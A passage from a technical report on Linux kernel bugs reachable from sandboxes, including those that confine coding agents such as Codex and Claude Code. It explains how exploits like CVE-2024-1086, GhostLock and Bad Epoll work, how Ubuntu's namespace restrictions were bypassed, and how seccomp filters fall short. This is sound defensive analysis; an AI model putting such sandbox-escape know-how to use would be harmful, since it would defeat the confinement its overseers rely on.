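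That bug was in nf_tables, the part of the kernel that applies firewall rules to packets. A rule ends in a verdict, such as "accept" or "drop", and a drop can include an error number to return. Error numbers should be negative, but Red Hat's *CVE-2024-1086* explains that the code that set up verdicts also allowed positive ones, one of which has the same value as "accept". The kernel would then free the dropped packet's memory but return a result that the next piece of code treated as "accepted", so that code kept processing the packet and freed it again. After a double free, the kernel can allocate the same memory for two purposes at once, much as in a use-after-free.

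The exploit needed nf_tables and a user namespace. The finder's abstract, reproduced in inks' *Flipping Pages*, reports that it succeeded in 93% to 99% of attempts on kernels with extra protections. An administrator could stop it by blocking the nf_tables module from loading or by disabling user namespaces, but Red Hat warned against disabling user namespaces on its OpenShift container platform, which needs them.

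CVE-2025-38617 is a much older bug in packet sockets, which give programs copies of the packets on a network interface. Tools such as Wireshark rely on them. The program and the kernel can share a ring of memory buffers for speed. While the kernel replaces the ring, it disconnects the socket from the interface so that no packet arrives halfway through. It also has to set the socket's protocol number to zero, because other kernel code reconnects any socket with a non-zero number when its interface comes up. The kernel did this only if the socket was receiving packets. If the interface was down, the number stayed, and the kernel could reconnect the socket if the interface came up during the replacement. The kernel could then write an incoming packet into a ring it had just freed.

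Calif's *A Race Within A Race* dates the bug to Linux 2.6.12, in 2005, and the fix to 6.16. The bug may be older. According to the fix's commit message (Whisonant 2025, *net/packet*), the locking code involved predates the kernel's change history, which begins with 2.6.12. Developers had earlier fixed a very similar race in a neighbouring function without noticing this one.

The user namespace gave the attacker CAP_NET_RAW, which is needed to create the socket. A private network namespace provided an interface that the attacker could bring up and down at will, which an ordinary user cannot do to the machine's real network. Quang Le, who found the bug, submitted an exploit to Google's kernelCTF reward programme. It gained root and escaped from a container, but a reader who tried it locally reported that it mostly crashed the kernel, so it may be less reliable than Calif's account suggests.

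Vendors' severity ratings do not always take user namespaces into account. In *CVE-2025-38617*, Red Hat gives this bug a preliminary score of 4.1 out of 10 because it says only highly privileged users can reach the code, and it predicts nothing worse than a crash. The score from cve.org, the public register of such bugs, is 7.8. Red Hat gave CVE-2024-1086 a 7.8 and a "low" privilege requirement, although that bug also depends on a capability from a namespace. Red Hat Enterprise Linux does not restrict unprivileged user namespaces at all, as Pumpkin (2025) notes in *The Journey of Bypassing Ubuntu's Unprivileged Namespace Restriction*. The 4.1 is therefore hard to defend, and anyone who installed fixes in order of Red Hat's scores would have installed this one late.

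MITRE's *CVE-2026-53266* (2026) describes a bug that let firewall code for network bridges write chosen bytes into a file's cached pages, like the bugs in the previous section. The kernel project scored the bug 8.8. It rated the required privilege as low because a user namespace supplies CAP_NET_ADMIN, and said the write could plausibly cross a sandbox boundary. CISA added the bug to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 18 September 2026, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-53266* (2026).

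### Should every program be able to create one?

The argument for restricting user namespaces is that few programs need them, while any program can use one to attack the kernel. Without one, an attacker has to find a bug in the smaller part of the kernel that is open to every program. Google's kernelCTF pays less for exploits that need user namespaces, which suggests its organisers consider them less valuable. An AppArmor developer writes of user namespaces, in Launchpad's *Comment 5 for bug 2063976*, that the number of exploit chains "has forced us to start locking them down". A restricted system can still allow user namespaces for a list of programs that need them, without affecting other programs.

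Opponents of restricting user namespaces answer that the namespaces let a program confine itself without an administrator's permission. Browsers use them this way to sandbox untrusted code from websites. One Hacker News commenter argues that browser sandboxing matters more than local privilege escalation, because attackers can reach a browser from anywhere, whereas a local root exploit is useful only to someone already running code on the machine. Another, in the discussion under birdculture's *OSS-SEC* (2025), says Ubuntu's restriction leaves systems less secure overall.

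An older way to build a sandbox, without user namespaces, is to use a setuid helper, which runs as root just long enough to set up the sandbox. Another commenter on Hacker News notes that both bubblewrap and Chromium can do this. It exposes less of the kernel, but a mistake in the helper can give an attacker root without any kernel bug. It also limits sandboxing to programs with a helper that an administrator has installed.

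For coding agents, opponents of a blanket ban on user namespaces have the better argument. A sandbox protects the developer's account from much harm even when the kernel has bugs, and if bubblewrap cannot start, some developers will run the agent without a sandbox. This argument justifies letting bubblewrap or a browser create a namespace, but it doesn't justify letting a test that runs inside bubblewrap create another one.

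### Ubuntu's restriction and the ways around it

Ubuntu first shipped its restriction on user namespaces in version 23.10, one release before turning it on by default. When a program without its own AppArmor profile creates a user namespace, the kernel allows it but moves the process to a profile that denies every capability. The process becomes user 0 in its namespace but can do very little there. Some programs, such as Chrome, have profiles that let them keep their capabilities.

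Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* presents the AppArmor restriction as an alternative to a switch that disables unprivileged user namespaces everywhere. That switch breaks desktop environments, Flatpak and container tools, so Ubuntu regards it as fit only for emergencies.

The hard part is choosing the exceptions. Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* explains that the standard `unshare` command got none because it runs any program the user names, so malware could start itself through it. Ubuntu at first withheld an exception from bubblewrap for the same reason. The current bubblewrap profile avoids this problem because its exception covers only bubblewrap, not the programs it runs.

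Programs without a profile broke, including the Wikipedia reader Wike, according to OMG! Ubuntu (2024). The same article reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, said its set of profiles might never be complete. In 2025 the restriction stopped the desktop from loading its wallpaper in test versions of the Ubuntu 25.10 live session, because the image loader used a bubblewrap sandbox, according to Launchpad's *Cannot unshare userns in livecd*. The developers fixed this by disabling the restriction there.

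Qualys reported three bypasses of Ubuntu's user namespace restrictions to Ubuntu in January 2025 and published them in March. Each uses the permissions of a program on the exception list. A process could switch to such a program's profile with a standard AppArmor tool, start its commands through BusyBox (a small shell on the list), or load its own code into a listed program such as the Nautilus file manager. The bypasses gave an attacker full capabilities only inside a namespace, so taking over the machine still required a kernel bug. Qualys added that most other distributions give ordinary users these capabilities by default, so no bypass is needed there.

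Ubuntu replied that the bypasses were limits of a hardening measure, not vulnerabilities, and that imperfect protection was better than none. It added that programs properly confined by AppArmor still benefit. Qualys demonstrated the bypasses from an ordinary login, where processes have no AppArmor profile. If an agent's sandbox uses bubblewrap under Ubuntu's current profile, its commands start with their capabilities already denied, so the published bypasses may well fail there, but Qualys did not test that case.

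A setting that blocks the profile switch had existed since 2023. Ledkov (2023), in *apparmor*, records that Ubuntu left it off because it broke existing software, most notably the container manager LXD. Pumpkin found a variant of the same bypass within a few hours of reading the kernel code and reports that Ubuntu has enabled the setting by default since 25.04. The setting alone does not address BusyBox or Nautilus, whose profiles Ubuntu advised administrators to remove where they could. Running LXD disables the whole restriction, so a developer who has it installed for other work could easily lose the protection without realising it.

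In March 2026, Qualys' *CrackArmor* reported nine flaws in AppArmor itself. One let any local user load, replace or remove AppArmor profiles, so an attacker could add an exception and create user namespaces with full capabilities, even on a machine with every known bypass closed. Other flaws, in the kernel code that reads the profiles, gave root on Ubuntu 24.04 and Debian 13, so a mechanism meant to keep attackers away from kernel bugs had also added some. Ubuntu issued kernel fixes along with updates to other software that blocked the attack, and advised users to install both.

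The attack loaded a profile by tricking a setuid program into passing on the attacker's data with root's authority. In a sandbox that sets no_new_privs, the program would not have that authority, so the attack should fail at this step. This is an inference from how the flag works, because Qualys again worked from an ordinary login.

The restriction has had at least one clear success. Pedit COW, a root exploit for a bug in the kernel's traffic-scheduling code, became public in June 2026. Ubuntu's *pedit COW kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* lists every release since 18.04 as affected, but says AppArmor blocks the exploit's path in 26.04. According to the security company Penligent's summary of the exploit's notes, it works on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 and Debian 13, and the result on Ubuntu depends on how AppArmor restricts user namespaces. So the restriction can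 work against a real bug once its exceptions are tight enough, which took Ubuntu about two years from 24.04.

It does nothing against bugs that need no capability, such as Copy Fail. The RxRPC half of Dirty Frag is another such bug, as trackr.live's *Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284, CVE-2026-43500)* points out.

### What other distributions do

Most distributions leave unprivileged user namespaces unrestricted. SELinux, which Red Hat's distributions use instead of AppArmor, had gained some ability to control them by 2024, but the AppArmor developer quoted above said SELinux policies were not yet really using it.

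On Debian and Ubuntu, an administrator can turn off user namespaces for unprivileged users only. On other distributions, Solar Designer notes, the usual method is to set the number of permitted user namespaces to zero, which also stops root from starting containers that use them.

Solar Designer recommends the milder step of disabling only network namespaces where that is enough, and Apptainer advises its users to do so where possible. This would have stopped the published exploits for CVE-2024-1086 and CVE-2025-38617, but not those for CVE-2022-0185, which need only a user namespace and a mount namespace. The setting also affects root, so Docker and Podman have to share the host's network, and some system services need changes. It is a poor fit for coding agents because neither Codex nor Claude Code could build its normal sandbox without a network namespace.

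A kernel setting suggested on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2024) would limit how deeply a process can nest namespaces before capabilities stop working, and it would work on any distribution. With a limit of one, bubblewrap could still build its sandbox, but capabilities would not work in a namespace created inside that sandbox. An attacker outside any sandbox could still use capabilities in a first-level namespace, so the setting would mainly protect the kernel from sandboxed processes.

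### Using a namespace for set-up, then denying new ones

A sandbox tool can get much the same effect today without help from the distribution. Bubblewrap needs capabilities only while it sets up mounts and networks, and it drops them before starting the command. The tool also has to stop the command from creating a new user namespace, because the command would regain a full set of capabilities inside it.

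Bubblewrap has an option to stop a command from creating more user namespaces. It sets the limit on user namespaces to one, then moves the command into a nested namespace, which uses up that limit. The command cannot raise the limit because it has no privileges in the outer namespace, where the limit is set. Openwall notes that the option does not work in the setuid version of bubblewrap.

A seccomp filter can also stop sandboxed programs from creating user namespaces. Leadbeater (2023), in *New Linux kernel NetFilter flaw gives attackers root privileges*, suggests blocking `unshare`, `clone` and `setns`. The sandboxing tool must apply the filter after it has built the sandbox, or the filter would block calls the tool needs. Programs also use `clone` to start ordinary processes and threads, so the filter must block it only when its argument requests a new user namespace. A newer call, `clone3`,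 keeps this argument in memory, where a seccomp filter cannot read it, which is the same problem Docker had with `socketcall`. The filter can make `clone3` fail as if the kernel did not support it, and common libraries then fall back to `clone`.

Flatpak, which packages desktop applications, uses one or the other of these methods to deny nested namespaces. This limits programs that sandbox themselves. Firefox's own sandbox, for example, runs without namespaces inside Flatpak. If a coding agent denied nested namespaces, tests that start a browser could fail, because Chromium may not run unless the test turns off part of its sandbox. Most projects would be little affected, and the agent could allow exceptions for the few that need them.

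On a distribution that leaves user namespaces open to unprivileged users, blocking a confined command from creating them would put all three main bugs in this section out of its reach. Codex's default filter already blocks the sockets that a process needs to set nf_tables rules or receive raw packets, and that alone would have stopped CVE-2024-1086 and CVE-2025-38617. But CVE-2022-0185 is reached through `fsconfig`, which needs no socket, so on a vulnerable kernel a command in that sandbox could have created a new user namespace and reached the bug.

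## Which kernel bugs can a tightly filtered process still reach?

Denying a process new user namespaces keeps it from reaching kernel code that requires a capability. A seccomp filter can go further and block every system call except those the confined programs need to run.

A filter should be able to block both io_uring and AF_ALG sockets without breaking much software. Most software doesn't use io_uring, which accounted for a large share of the early exploits in Google's reward programme and which Codex's filter already blocks. Most programs also encrypt data with an ordinary library and never open the AF_ALG sockets that Copy Fail depends on.

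Other features have to stay available. A program with several threads needs locks so that two threads don't change the same data at once. Linux thread libraries build these locks on a system call named `futex`, which puts a thread to sleep until the lock it needs is free. According to a comment on *CVE-2014-3153*, a Mozilla bug report opened by Hylands, `futex` tends to be the most frequent system call. Web servers, browsers and many language runtimes depend on epoll, which lets a program wait for events on many files and connections at once. Every program uses the memory-management calls to get memory and load libraries. Unix sockets have to stay available too, and Codex's filter deliberately allows them.

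Bugs in these features are rarer than bugs in the rest of the kernel, but a filter protects much less against them. In the five cases below, the attacker needed only the ability to run code, without any capability or user namespace.

### CVE-2014-3153 and priority inheritance

Some `futex` operations support priority inheritance. If an urgent thread is waiting for a lock that a less urgent thread holds, the kernel can lend the holder the waiter's priority so that it releases the lock sooner. To do this, the kernel keeps an entry for each waiting thread on that thread's kernel stack, the scratch memory used while handling one system call. The entry is valid only until the call ends.

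A researcher known as Pinkie Pie found CVE-2014-3153, a bug that could make the kernel leave such an entry in its queue too long. Cook (2014), a kernel developer, explained on the oss-security mailing list that further system calls could change the entry, and that the kernel could then run the attacker's code when it woke the waiter. Cook called the fix especially urgent because most Linux sandboxes allow `futex`. On the same list, Felker (2014) called the bug probably the biggest Linux flaw in five years because it worked "even from extremely tight sandboxes".

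The bug appeared to affect every kernel up to 3.14.5. Hylands used TowelRoot, a public tool that exploited the bug, to get root on a Nexus 5 phone.

### CVE-2017-5123 and the missing address check

A program calls `waitid` to learn that a program it started has finished. The kernel writes the answer to an address that the caller supplies, so it must first check that the address is in the program's memory, not the kernel's. Developers lost this check when they reworked `waitid` for Linux 4.13 (Cook, 2017, *CVE-2017-5123 Linux kernel v4.13 waitid() not calling access_ok()*). Any local user could then make the kernel write over its own memory. The fix was due in 4.13.7, about six weeks after 4.13 was released.

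Chris Salls found CVE-2017-5123, a bug in the `waitid` system call, and used it to break out of Chrome's sandbox. In *Exploiting CVE-2017-5123 with full protections. SMEP, SMAP, and the Chrome Sandbox!*, he considers Chrome's filter fairly effective in general, because most kernel vulnerabilities are in system calls that it blocks. But sandboxes commonly allow `waitid`.

The filter stopped the confined process from creating child processes, and without children `waitid` could write only zeros. But the kernel's record for each thread contains a flag that turns the filter on, and the exploit used the zeros to clear that flag. The process could then create children, write other values and become root. Clearing the flag worked about half the time, and the kernel crashed the other half.

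### CVE-2025-38236 and Chrome's renderer

Unix sockets have an option for sending one "out-of-band" byte, which the receiver can read before the rest of the data. Project Zero (2025), Google's team for finding unknown flaws, reports that almost nothing except Oracle products uses it. Kernels with Unix sockets still had it on by default, and until December 2024 nobody could build such a kernel without it.

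After the receiver reads such a byte, an empty entry stays in the queue. In mid-2024, a fix for a minor fault in how later reads handled these entries introduced two use-after-free bugs. Google's automated tester, syzkaller, found one of them within about two months. The other, CVE-2025-38236, affected Linux 6.9 and later. It involved two empty entries in a row and took eight system calls to trigger, compared with six for the bug syzkaller found. When a tester combines calls more or less at random, its chance of finding the right sequence falls exponentially with the sequence's length. A Project Zero researcher found CVE-2025-38236 in June 2025 by reading the code.

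The bug does not depend on timing, so the right sequence triggers it every time. Chrome's filter allowed Unix sockets and did not check the flags passed when sending data. Code in a renderer, the confined process that handles a web page, could therefore trigger the bug even though Chrome never uses the option. On Debian 13, the researcher went from running code in the renderer to being able to change arbitrary kernel memory.

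Chrome's filter blocked some of the usual aids to exploitation, but the researcher found substitutes. In place of a blocked method for pausing the kernel while it copies data, the exploit used ordinary memory-management calls, which gave a similar pause of roughly half a second to a second. The filter also blocked the call that reports which processor a thread is running on, but the standard C library can find this out without a system call. The exploit used more than a dozen kernel interfaces. Project Zero judged that the renderer obviously needed some of them, while others looked like unnecessary exposure.

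### Bad Epoll

Bad Epoll (CVE-2026-46242) is a race between two pieces of code that close epoll objects, in which one frees an object while the other is still writing to it. *CVE-2026-46242 ("Bad Epoll") local privilege escalation on Linux, including Android* (Schaumann, 2026) reproduces the account of Jaeyoung Chung of Seoul National University, who found the bug. The bug entered the kernel in April 2023 and first shipped in Linux 6.4. Developers fixed it in April 2026.

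The collision has to happen within about six processor instructions, so an ordinary attempt almost never succeeds. Chung's exploit widens that window and retries without crashing the kernel. It worked 99% of the time on one kernel in Google's kernelCTF programme and 98% on another. *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (gHale, 2026) reports that Google paid $92,337 for it.

Chung says that Chrome's renderer sandbox blocks almost every other kernel bug but that code inside it can trigger this epoll bug. Chung describes a full escape from Chrome only as a possibility. Still, it is hard to see how a filter could block the bug. Administrators can unload the modules behind Copy Fail, but they can't disable epoll, which is a core part of the kernel.

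Careful reading of epoll's code, only about 2,500 lines, was not enough to find every bug. Anthropic's Mythos model missed Bad Epoll even though it found another exploitable race introduced by the same 2023 change. Chung suggests that the tiny timing window made Bad Epoll hard to imagine, and that KASAN, the kernel's main detector of memory errors, usually gave no warning of it. The maintainers' first patch was also wrong, and a correct one took two months.

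### GhostLock and the argument over mitigation

GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) is another bug in priority inheritance. A thread can use a system call to move a sleeping thread from one lock's queue to another's. If the move would create a deadlock, the kernel has to undo it and clear the sleeping thread's pointer to its queue entry. The kernel mistakenly cleared the calling thread's pointer instead. The sleeping thread kept its old pointer, which referred to stack memory that the kernel could reuse once that thread's system call ended.

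Cozystack's *CVE-2026-43499 (GhostLock)* (2026) dates the flaw to Linux 2.6.39, released in 2011, so it was already present when developers fixed the same part of the kernel in 2014 after Pinkie Pie's discovery. According to Monarx, the security company Nebula found the flaw with its AI-assisted tool, VEGA, and disclosed it in July 2026. ITPro reports Nebula's claim that its exploit is 97% reliable and can escape containers.

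Nebula also combined GhostLock with a Firefox bug so that a malicious web page could take over a phone running Android 17. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports that the exploit used GhostLock directly from Firefox's confined process. Nebula thought Android's weaker sandbox made this easier but doubted that a stronger desktop sandbox would have prevented it, though it had not completed the full chain on a PC.

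On the oss-security list, Thomas Orgis of the University of Hamburg reported that the public test program crashed a current Ubuntu system, and noted that there was no kernel module to block. Solar Designer (2026) agreed that "since futex is core functionality there's no good mitigation". He also listed three other recent `futex` bugs with the same severity score, but did not know whether they were as bad.

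Nebula disagreed in part. It replied, under the name Vega Agent (2026), that GhostLock was exploitable largely because the kernel does a poor job of hiding where its code and data are in memory. The kernel places them at random addresses when it starts, to make them hard to find. GhostLock gives an attacker one restricted write but reveals no addresses, so the exploit has to learn them in another way, and several are known. Nebula conceded that trying to keep addresses secret from a program on the same machine is nearly hopeless, but argued that better randomisation would still make bugs of this kind much harder to use.

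Its more practical suggestion was a setting that randomly shifts the kernel stack at each system call. GhostLock depends on new data landing exactly where the old queue entry was, and Nebula calculated that the setting would keep the chance of success below 2%. Zaidi (2026), in *Mitigating GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499, CVE-2026-53163) on Rocky Linux 8, 9, 10*, puts the shift at about five bits, or 32 possible positions. A blind guess would then have about a 3% chance, which is close to Nebula's figure. The 97% success rate presumably applies to systems without this protection. Rocky Linux 9 has the setting but leaves it off by default, and Rocky Linux 8 lacks it.

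Nebula considered a 2% chance of success per attempt low enough for a personal computer or a server. That is reasonable if a failed attempt crashes the machine, because a developer would notice after a few crashes. If failures were harmless, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The same setting also failed to stop Project Zero's exploit, which could read kernel memory, check the stack's position and try again until it was right. The randomisation even helped the exploit by lining up pieces of memory that would otherwise never have overlapped. The setting is worth turning on against GhostLock, but it is not a general defence against bugs in core code.

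### Refusing part of a system call

A seccomp filter can't block `futex` altogether, but it can refuse particular operations. It can read the operation because that is a number among the call's arguments, unlike the socket type in `socketcall`, which is stored in memory.

Chromium did this in 2014. Its developers first blocked the one operation behind CVE-2014-3153. A commenter on the Mozilla report doubted that this was enough, since another operation might have had the same effect. In September, *Linux sandbox* (jln, 2014) replaced the rule with a list of permitted operations that excluded priority inheritance entirely. GhostLock needs one of the excluded operations, so the list would also have stopped that bug, which nobody found for twelve years, if the list was still in force. A later proposed Chromium patch would allow priority inheritance again where the system supports it.

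Firefox had not adopted a similar rule by October 2025, when jld's proposal for one, *Block priority-inheriting futexes in sandboxed processes if possible*, was still open. jld believed that Firefox did not use these operations, but Mozilla's audio developers were interested in using them to give sound-processing threads real-time priority. A comment on the proposal mentions another kernel bug in priority inheritance, from 2021. Nebula's doubt about desktop sandboxes is plausible for Firefox, but it does not hold for a sandbox with Chromium's 2014 rule.

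Chromium's experience suggests that most threaded applications would still work if the operation behind GhostLock were filtered, though Zaidi argues that they would break. A browser runs many threads, and Chromium's developers expected its confined processes to work with the whole group of related operations blocked. Ordinary locks use the plain wait and wake operations. Filtering would affect programs that ask for priority inheritance, such as audio software and other real-time systems, and a project that tests such software would need an exception.

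Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-010 Locking Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) says systems that don't use priority-inheritance locks are less exposed. This is hard to rely on because an attacker's program can request operations on these locks even if nothing else on the machine uses them, though a filter can refuse the request.

More generally, Project Zero says that core system calls often have flags that switch on obscure features, and that these features tend to have more bugs than the ones a sandbox is meant to allow. Besides priority inheritance, its examples are a flag that creates memory areas with very large pages, used mainly by databases, and a flag that turns an ordinary pipe into a channel for kernel notifications. Chrome now also blocks sending out-of-band bytes.

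| Bug | Affected kernels | Reported reliability | What a filter would have to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2014-3153 | Up to 3.14.5 | No figure; a public rooting tool used it | Priority-inheritance operations |
| CVE-2017-5123 | 4.13 to 4.13.6 | About 50% from Chrome's sandbox | All of `waitid` |
| CVE-2025-38236 | 6.9 until the 2025 fix | Triggers without a race | Out-of-band bytes on Unix sockets |
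| Bad Epoll | 6.4 until the 2026 fix | 98% to 99% | All of epoll |
| GhostLock | 2.6.39 until the 2026 fix | 97%, or below 2% with stack randomisation | Priority-inheritance operations |

Three of the five bugs were in features that most programs never use, so a more detailed filter could have blocked them with little disruption. But whoever wrote the filter would have had to identify those features in advance. Chrome has the best-known filter of this kind, and its developers added the rules on priority inheritance and out-of-band bytes only after researchers showed that each feature was dangerous.

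### Why Landlock barely changes the picture

Landlock's rules apply only when a process requests an object such as a file or a network port. A thread waiting for a lock supplies only an address in its own memory. A process also doesn't open a file or contact anything outside itself when it creates an epoll object, requests information about its own child or makes a pair of connected Unix sockets. Landlock therefore blocks none of the five cases, and the faulty code runs as usual.

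Landlock can help with kernel code that a process reaches through a file. Many hardware drivers, for example, take requests through special files in `/dev`, so a process that cannot open a driver's file cannot send it requests. Bubblewrap can do much the same by giving the sandbox a `/dev` folder with only a few harmless devices. The newer Landlock rules on namespaces and capabilities would block bugs that need a capability, but none of these five bugs needs one.

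### How tight can a coding agent's filter be?

Codex's filter has no rule against epoll, `waitid` or any `futex` operation, and going by Anthropic's description, neither does Claude Code's optional filter. On a vulnerable kernel, a command confined by either tool should therefore have been able to reach CVE-2014-3153, CVE-2017-5123, Bad Epoll and GhostLock. Codex probably exposed the Unix-socket bug too. Claude Code's optional block on Unix sockets would have kept a command from reaching that bug only if the block also covers `socketpair`, a separate call that creates a pair of connected sockets.

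Both filters list what they block, so a system call that kernel developers add later is allowed until someone writes a rule for it. CVE-2026-31554, another bug on Solar Designer's list, is in `futex_requeue`, a separate call added to Linux years after the original `futex`. A filter that lists only permitted calls would have blocked `futex_requeue` by default.

Such a list suits Chrome, whose developers know what a renderer is supposed to do. A coding agent has to run whatever compilers, package managers, databases and test suites a project uses, and these change. A developer on Launchpad blamed a long series of crashes on a filter of this type, which needed updating whenever the standard C library began to use different system calls. If an agent's sandbox failed that often, many developers would turn it off.

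A longer blocklist is more realistic for an agent. Besides io_uring and new user namespaces, it could block all unusual socket types, priority-inheritance operations and out-of-band bytes, with exceptions for the few projects that need them. That would have prevented a confined command from reaching GhostLock or CVE-2025-38236. Bad Epoll would still have been reachable, because a test suite that starts a Node.js server needs epoll, and the filter cannot distinguish that server's calls from an attacker's.

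## How many working root exploits appear each year?

About ten to thirty kernel flaws a year get a publicly known, working root exploit. The range is wide because people count different things. News reports often give figures in the thousands, which count bug fixes that might matter for security.

### Why CVE counts mislead

A CVE number identifies one entry in the public register of security flaws. The kernel project has assigned the numbers for Linux since February 2024, and it assigns them freely. *CVEs*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, says that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable and that this is often unclear when developers fix it, so the team that assigns the numbers is "overly cautious". Three or four senior engineers review every change that goes into a stable kernel and vote on whether it gets a number, according to *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't,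 and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026).

The kernel's CVE team had assigned 10,000 CVE numbers by about the end of 2025. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a kernel maintainer, sorted them by the year of the fix. About 5,600 were for fixes made in 2024 and 2025, and nearly all the rest were for fixes from 2021 to 2023, because the team also reviewed old fixes. The kernel project was the largest issuer of CVE numbers in 2025, according to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman*. It issued another 2,308 in the first half of 2026, compared with Microsoft's 843, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* (2026). Kroah-Hartman takes this as a sign of responsible reporting. After the project published 432 numbers in about 31 hours in July 2026, Peter Gutmann asked on the oss-security list whether this was "malicious compliance".

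Severity scores do little to identify which kernel vulnerabilities will yield working root exploits. Przymus and colleagues found that the great majority of scored kernel CVEs have the same profile, in which a local user with an ordinary account can easily carry out the attack without anyone else's help. Copy Fail's score of 7.8 did not stand out.

In July 2026 Sultan Alsawaf, a kernel engineer at the Linux vendor CIQ, used Anthropic's Claude models to sort all 481 kernel CVEs published since the start of the month. Cheaper models discarded the obvious non-issues, and stronger ones read the source code to see whether an attacker could exploit the rest. Claude then tried to refute each finding in another pass. Nine flaws were left, each serious only on particular machines, such as servers that provide network storage. The sorting cost $192, or about 40 cents per CVE.

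The models made at least one doubtful exclusion. They set aside CVE-2026-53359 as a real flaw that was "already fixed upstream", but that is true of nearly every entry, because the kernel project normally issues CVE numbers only once a fix exists. The flaw, called Januscape, allows an escape from virtual machines, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) lists it with public exploit code. Even if the models missed a few more like it, only a small percentage of the 481 would be dangerous.

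### Counting exploits instead

*SoK*, a paper by Hu, Ding and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, collects 121 public exploits for 102 kernel flaws since 2015, an average of about ten flaws a year. The exploits come from contest entries, conference talks, academic papers and researchers' blogs. The collection includes only exploits that an ordinary local user could run and that depend on memory errors in the kernel's own software. It excludes attacks that rely on processor faults or on file systems. A logic bug like Copy Fail might not have qualified. The paper gives no yearly breakdown, so the number could vary widely from year to year.

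Google has paid for kernel exploits since 2020, at first through kCTF, a programme that invited researchers to attack its Kubernetes service. In 2023, Google reviewed 42 of the exploits it had received. Over the previous year, 60% of submissions had used io_uring, which Codex's filter now blocks. About $1 million of the $1.8 million Google had paid out was for io_uring exploits. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defences also used io_uring. Google then limited io_uring in its own products and moved kernel exploits to a new programme, kernelCTF.

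In kernelCTF, a researcher attacks a test machine and retrieves a secret "flag" to prove that the exploit worked. The rules that Google published in the period of Linux 6.1 and 6.6 offered these rewards:

| Target or bonus | Reward |
|---|---|
| Newest long-term kernel, with io_uring off | $21,337 |
| Bonus if the exploit works in at least 90% of runs | $10,000 |
| Bonus if it needs no unprivileged user namespace | $20,000 |
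| Bonus if the bug was neither fixed nor public | $20,000 |
| Google's server system, without user namespaces or io_uring | $21,000 |
| Google's server system, with either of them | $10,500 |

Google rewards only the first exploit submitted for each version of the long-term kernel, the main target, and it changes the version every two to four weeks. It can therefore pay for only about 13 to 26 exploits a year on that target, however many researchers could write.

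The best yearly series comes from gVisor, whose developers list serious flaws that affect Kubernetes, mainly those in Google's security bulletins. They keep the list to show what gVisor protects against, so they have some reason to make it long. A flaw can also be listed without a public exploit. Some entries are unrelated to the kernel, such as flaws in the download tool curl, container software and NVIDIA's graphics products. The table excludes these and is based on the assumption that the entries are in the same order as the yearly totals.

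| Year | Kernel CVE numbers | Kernel entries in gVisor's list | Most common area in those entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 756 | 2 | None |
| 2022 | 2,088 | 15 | io_uring (7) |
| 2023 | 1,511 | 12 | Packet scheduling (6) |
| 2024 | 3,165 | 16 | Firewall code (7) |
| 2025 | 2,460 | 28 | Packet scheduling (11) |
| 2026 | 2,308 by the end of June | 23 by early August | Firewall code (6) |

The CVE figures up to 2025 come from Kroah-Hartman. They are grouped by year of fix and include a few CVE numbers that the project later rejected. The 2026 figure is based on date of issue. In 2024 and 2025, gVisor's list had about one entry for every 130 kernel CVEs. It has only three entries for the years before 2021, including Dirty COW, but that low count reflects when people began keeping records more than how safe the kernel was.

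### Bringing 2026 up to December

The University of Wisconsin's tracker has nine rows up to 7 July 2026, covering ten flaws if Dirty Frag and Fragnesia are counted separately. It lists public exploit code for all ten, and the university marks two, Copy Fail and Bad Epoll, as exploited in real attacks. Two others are borderline cases for a count of kernel root exploits, because Januscape starts from inside a virtual machine and the tracker places CIFSwitch in cifs-utils, a set of helper programs outside the kernel.

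GhostLock followed in July. In September, CISA added the bridge-firewall bug CVE-2026-53266 to its list of exploited flaws. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six more Linux flaws became public in October, one with a working root exploit and no merged fix. That brings the total to thirteen flaws with a working exploit.

Three others may belong in the count. Qualys's CrackArmor flaws gave root on Ubuntu and Debian in March. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reports that Anthropic exploited a networking bug to run commands as root on servers that use MPTCP, an extension of TCP that can spread one connection over several network paths. In late November, *Linux users beware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported NFS2ROOT, a heap overflow that had been in Linux for 12 years. Counting them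 brings the total to sixteen, which is certainly incomplete because gVisor's list for 2026 includes several flaws that never got a name or much press.

Surprisingly, gVisor's list gives little sign that 2026 is worse than 2025. Six of its 23 kernel entries for 2026 concern crashes or bypassing network rules. The other 17 describe flaws that let an attacker gain privileges or escape. At that pace, the full year would bring about 28 such flaws, the same as in 2025, when every entry was of this kind. Google may have labelled flaws more loosely in its 2025 bulletins, and it may yet add more for 2026. Still, 2026 stands out more for the quality of its exploits, such as those for Copy Fail and Bad Epoll, than for their number. Most of the 2025 entries were in packet scheduling and other network code, much of which an ordinary user can reach only through a user namespace.

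### Biases in the counts

Public exploits appear in the parts of the kernel where somebody pays for them. In gVisor's list, io_uring falls from seven entries in 2022 to one in each of the next three years. By then Google had restricted io_uring in its products and disabled it on kernelCTF's main target, so researchers had less reason to look for bugs there, though the code may also have become safer. By 2025 packet scheduling accounted for 11 of the 28 entries, which is not good evidence that it had become the worst code in the kernel.

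Google's rules also affect which exploits become public. It pays only after the researcher has published the exploit, and recommends doing so 30 days after the flaw becomes public. Without the publication requirement, many of these exploits would probably have stayed private. In an earlier change, Google (2022) raised its top reward from $50,337 to $91,337 but limited payments for already-fixed bugs to one per software version. Changes like these can raise or lower the yearly count even if the kernel stays the same.

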